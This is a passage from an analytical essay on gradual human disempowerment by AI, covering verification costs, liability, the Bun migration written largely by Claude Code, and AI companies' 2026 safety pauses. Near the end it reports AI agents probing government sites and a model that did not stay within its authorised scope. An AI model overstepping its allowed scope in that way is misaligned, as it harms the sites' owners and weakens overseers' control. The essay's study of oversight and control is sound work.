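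Suppose a laboratory has 100 tasks spread evenly over this range, and mistakes in harder tasks take proportionally longer to come to light (*t* = *i*). At the start, *K* is 0.4, *B* is 0.5, and *w* and *S* are both 1. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| | Tasks that are cheaper to automate | Tasks that are affordable to check | Automated tasks that are too expensive to check |
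|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Computing power and knowledge double | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Reviewers lose a fifth of their experience | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| The company doubles its verification budget | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Catalini and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns of numbers the measurability gap. In the second row the gap is 30 tasks, even though the reviewers are as good as they were at the start and checking costs no more. AI now does those 30 tasks more cheaply than the people who used to do them, and the laboratory doesn't think the results are worth the cost of checking.

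Some of this unchecked work will look fine but fail to do what people wanted. The model puts the amount at

*X* = (1 − *τ*) · (1 − *s*) · *L*

where *L* is the amount of work AI does, *s* is the share of it that people can afford to check, and *τ* measures how closely the AI follows human intentions, from 0 to 1. In the third row, half of the automated tasks go unchecked. If *τ* is 0.9, 5 per cent of the AI's work is then worthless or harmful, although the company counts it as output.

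In this model, reviewers gain experience by doing the work, so they lose it as AI takes the work over. In the long run, their experience, *S*, is proportional to the hours they spend on ordinary tasks or deliberate practice. If AI takes half of those hours and nobody replaces them with practice, experience eventually halves. Experts also speed up this process when they correct AI systems, because companies can train the systems on those corrections.

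Young people seem to be getting fewer chances to learn. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI mostly did the work rather than helping people do it. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19 per cent, though its title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

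The model is theoretical, and its variables are hard to measure. Its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that checking tools improve more slowly than AI. In the second row of the example, tools that halved the time before mistakes were discovered would make all 100 tasks affordable to check. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in such tools and in simulated practice. They are wary of using AI to check AI, because both systems may miss the same mistakes.

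The model may also exaggerate the cost of checking. In it, checking costs the reviewer's wage for the whole time a mistake could stay hidden, on the assumption that she remains responsible until then. That is reasonable for an investor who won't know for years whether she chose well. But the biologist can reread an analysis in an hour, even if its flaws would otherwise take a year to appear.

However, the model assumes that a check works if somebody pays for it. Many reviewers in the experiments missed at least half of the errors, so a company that doubled its verification budget might gain much less safety than the last row suggests.

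### Who pays for a missed flaw?

A company may drop a worthwhile check because other people bear most of the harm from the errors it would catch. Suppose a missed flaw in one of the biologist's analyses does 10,000 dollars of damage, but her laboratory pays for only 1,000. At a 2 per cent error rate, each review leaves society about 90 dollars better off and the laboratory about 18 dollars worse off. The laboratory will therefore stop reviewing even if it estimates its own costs and benefits correctly.

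Liability can change that decision. The laboratory would break even on her reviews if it had to pay for about 2,500 dollars of the damage from each missed flaw, which is equivalent to raising *B* in the model. As with the payments Bauer proposes, the amount would have to be larger if some of the damage were never traced to the laboratory.

Customers can also make checking profitable. A customer who would lose 10,000 dollars from a flawed analysis has an expected loss of 200 dollars without review, and 80 dollars if the biologist catches 60 per cent of flaws. He should be willing to pay an extra 20 dollars for her time. But if he can't distinguish her from someone who approves everything, he will probably choose the cheaper laboratory.

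Competition favours whatever customers can see and are willing to pay for, which might be a warranty or a good safety record, so it doesn't always favour the company with the fewest checks.

Governments can require human checks too. Kulveit and colleagues support such rules but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will look for ways around them and countries without them may grow faster. That seems too pessimistic about some rules. Aviation and medicine have had expensive safety requirements for decades. A rule that covers everyone who sells in a country also doesn't disadvantage local companies there, though it could still hurt their exports. Requirements are more likely to last if the checks prevent accidents that voters notice, and will be much harder to defend if reviewers no longer find anything.

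### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They call this their median outcome and don't give it a probability.

*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI's effects will arrive slowly because a new capability has to pass through several stages before it changes how people work. In slides of the same title, Narayanan distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a language model, companies turn it into products such as a code editor, and people gradually adopt the products and adapt to them. A high score on a test of the model doesn't show that a product built on it is useful. A hospital, for example, might need years to connect a diagnostic system to its records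 and settle who is responsible for its mistakes.

Their companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, applies the argument to AI that improves itself. Many limits on what an AI system can do lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. More capability doesn't automatically bring more authority, because someone has to grant that authority. For example, a system that designs a better drug still needs permission to test it on patients.

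This is a good reply to people who assume that a sufficiently clever system will simply take charge, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to grant the authority themselves because their competitors are doing so. The guide's claim that these limits are, *and should be*, outside the system is partly a forecast and partly advice. The two sides disagree about whether people will follow the advice.

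Slow adoption doesn't settle whether people would lose control either, since gradual disempowerment could also take decades. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Slow adoption does give people more time to notice a problem and write rules than a sudden change would.

Current jobs fit the normal-technology view fairly well. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, who once seemed likely to be among the first to lose their jobs to AI. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI still can't operate without supervision or do any job that existed in 2022 from end to end.

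But the disempowerment picture also allows for rising wages. Kulveit and colleagues give a simple model in which wages rise while AI takes over part of the work, then collapse shortly before AI can do all of it. We therefore can't tell from radiologists' rising wages which side is right.

At the software company that told its engineers to double their output, developers moved into directing AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but colleagues reviewed a smaller share of code changes. People can therefore move into supervisory jobs while supervising a smaller share of the work.

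### Would there still be work for people?

Comparative advantage is economists' standard reason to expect that people will still have useful work even if AI is better at everything. The argument depends on AI's time being scarce.

Suppose an AI system can do 100 analyses or 200 data checks in an hour, and the biologist can do one analysis or ten checks. The system is far better at both. But if she spends an hour doing ten checks, she saves the system three minutes, in which it can do five more analyses, so the laboratory gets more done with her help.

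Her hour is then worth three minutes of the system's time. If the system costs 100 dollars an hour to run, the laboratory should pay her at most 5 dollars. If the price of computing falls by half and nothing else changes, the most she can earn also falls by half. She is also only worth including if the system spends less than three minutes working with her. If it spends four minutes preparing her files and formatting her answers, the laboratory does better without her, as in Gavenčiak's AI period.

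In a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, which Catalini and colleagues summarise, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker. Total wages are at least as high as before AGI because the economy is much more productive. But labour's share of GDP falls towards zero, and growth no longer needs human work. People might live well in that economy but have little economic leverage.

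Reviewers' prospects are better if some human step is indispensable. Catalini and colleagues discuss another model, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which the slowest step limits the whole process, so a task that only people can do becomes more valuable as AI speeds up the rest. Catalini and colleagues think verification could be that task. But reviewers would benefit only if companies were unable or unwilling to sell unverified work.

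Comparative advantage is also an argument about employment, and a job doesn't necessarily come with authority. The biologist in the example is useful because she does the checks that aren't worth the system's time. That doesn't imply she can reject an analysis or choose what to study.

### The dispute over Bun

Supervising AI keeps people in control only if they can tell when it goes wrong and do something about it. Programmers have been arguing about whether people can still do both with Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, which Anthropic bought in December 2025. In May 2026 Bun's developers replaced about 600,000 lines of code in the Zig programming language with more than a million lines in Rust. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote almost all of the new version in six days.

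*Bun's Migration from Zig to Rust as a Potential Case Study*, a post on an AI forum, calls the migration a toy model of gradual disempowerment. Bun's developers once knew their code line by line. Then they had AI write much of it, in a language they still knew well. Now they supervise the new code mainly through tests and AI audits. They could hardly have read it all first. At 400 lines an hour, reading a million lines takes 2,500 hours, or about 52 people working eight-hour days for six days.

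The programmer Simon Willison (2026) is much more positive. The developers had a test suite with a million assertions about how Bun behaves, and it worked for either language. When something went wrong, they fixed the process that generated the code rather than correcting the code by hand. Claude Code has run on the new version since June. It starts 10 per cent faster on Linux, and Willison reports that otherwise barely anyone noticed.

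This is good evidence that the new version works like the old one in ordinary use. It doesn't show how the code handles rare situations, or whether people will be able to maintain it in a few years.

Commenters under the forum post disagreed about what the developers had lost. One thought people had gained power, because they could now change software on a scale that used to be impossible, and that higher-level thinking was replacing the skill of reading code. Another answered that "all gradual disempowerment is local empowerment". Each team that delegates to AI can get more done, even if people as a whole end up with less influence. A third saw nothing new, since programmers have long pasted in code from the internet without understanding it.

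Most programmers stopped reading machine code decades ago and now rely on a compiler, a program that translates their instructions into it. Few people would call that a loss of control, but a compiler differs from Claude. It follows fixed rules, and the programmer can still read exactly what she told it to do. Claude may carry out the same request in different ways on different days, and tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test.

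In one respect, Bun's developers can now find problems more easily. Rust requires programmers to mark any code whose memory safety the compiler can't guarantee. The new version of Bun has more than 13,000 of these marks, compared with 73 in uv, a somewhat similar tool for Python. The old version had the same kind of risk, but without the marks to show where.

How much control the developers keep depends on whether they could repair Bun without Claude, or at least with another company's AI. If they could, they have given up some detailed knowledge but can do much more. Otherwise, they still choose the goals but depend on one supplier to carry them out. Bun may not suffer from this, because Anthropic is both its owner and the supplier. An independent company in the same position would have little choice if its supplier raised prices or withdrew the system.

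The case provides less evidence about competition. Bun's creator said he wanted the new version because he was tired of fixing memory leaks and crashes, and he doesn't seem to have feared a rival. People may give up close review just because an alternative is more convenient.

### A dropped pledge and a summer of pauses

AI companies themselves have had to choose between speed and caution. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

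This closely matches what Kulveit and colleagues predict. A policy like this restrains companies less as the race between them gets closer. If two companies are level, neither has a lead, so both would continue even if each would prefer that they both stopped.

Several voluntary pauses came after the news site Transformer headlined its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Besides its two-week pause in the summer, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

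OpenAI went further in September and paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI also abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

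These decisions are evidence against the view that competition makes any delay impossible. OpenAI gave up a release while its rivals were bringing out new models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

These pauses are weaker evidence that companies will keep paying for human checks. OpenAI acted after its agents had done things they weren't supposed to do. Releasing a model that exceeds its authority could have driven away customers and brought lawsuits, so caution may have been in its commercial interest. The pauses that have ended lasted only weeks. A company might accept a delay that short and still refuse to keep a check that slowed it down every year.

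The companies don't seem confident they can slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. On 29 September the three companies, Google, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

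OpenAI will face a harder test if a competitor overtakes it before its new safeguards are ready. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to keep waiting, with no law requiring it to and without knowing whether anyone else would wait.
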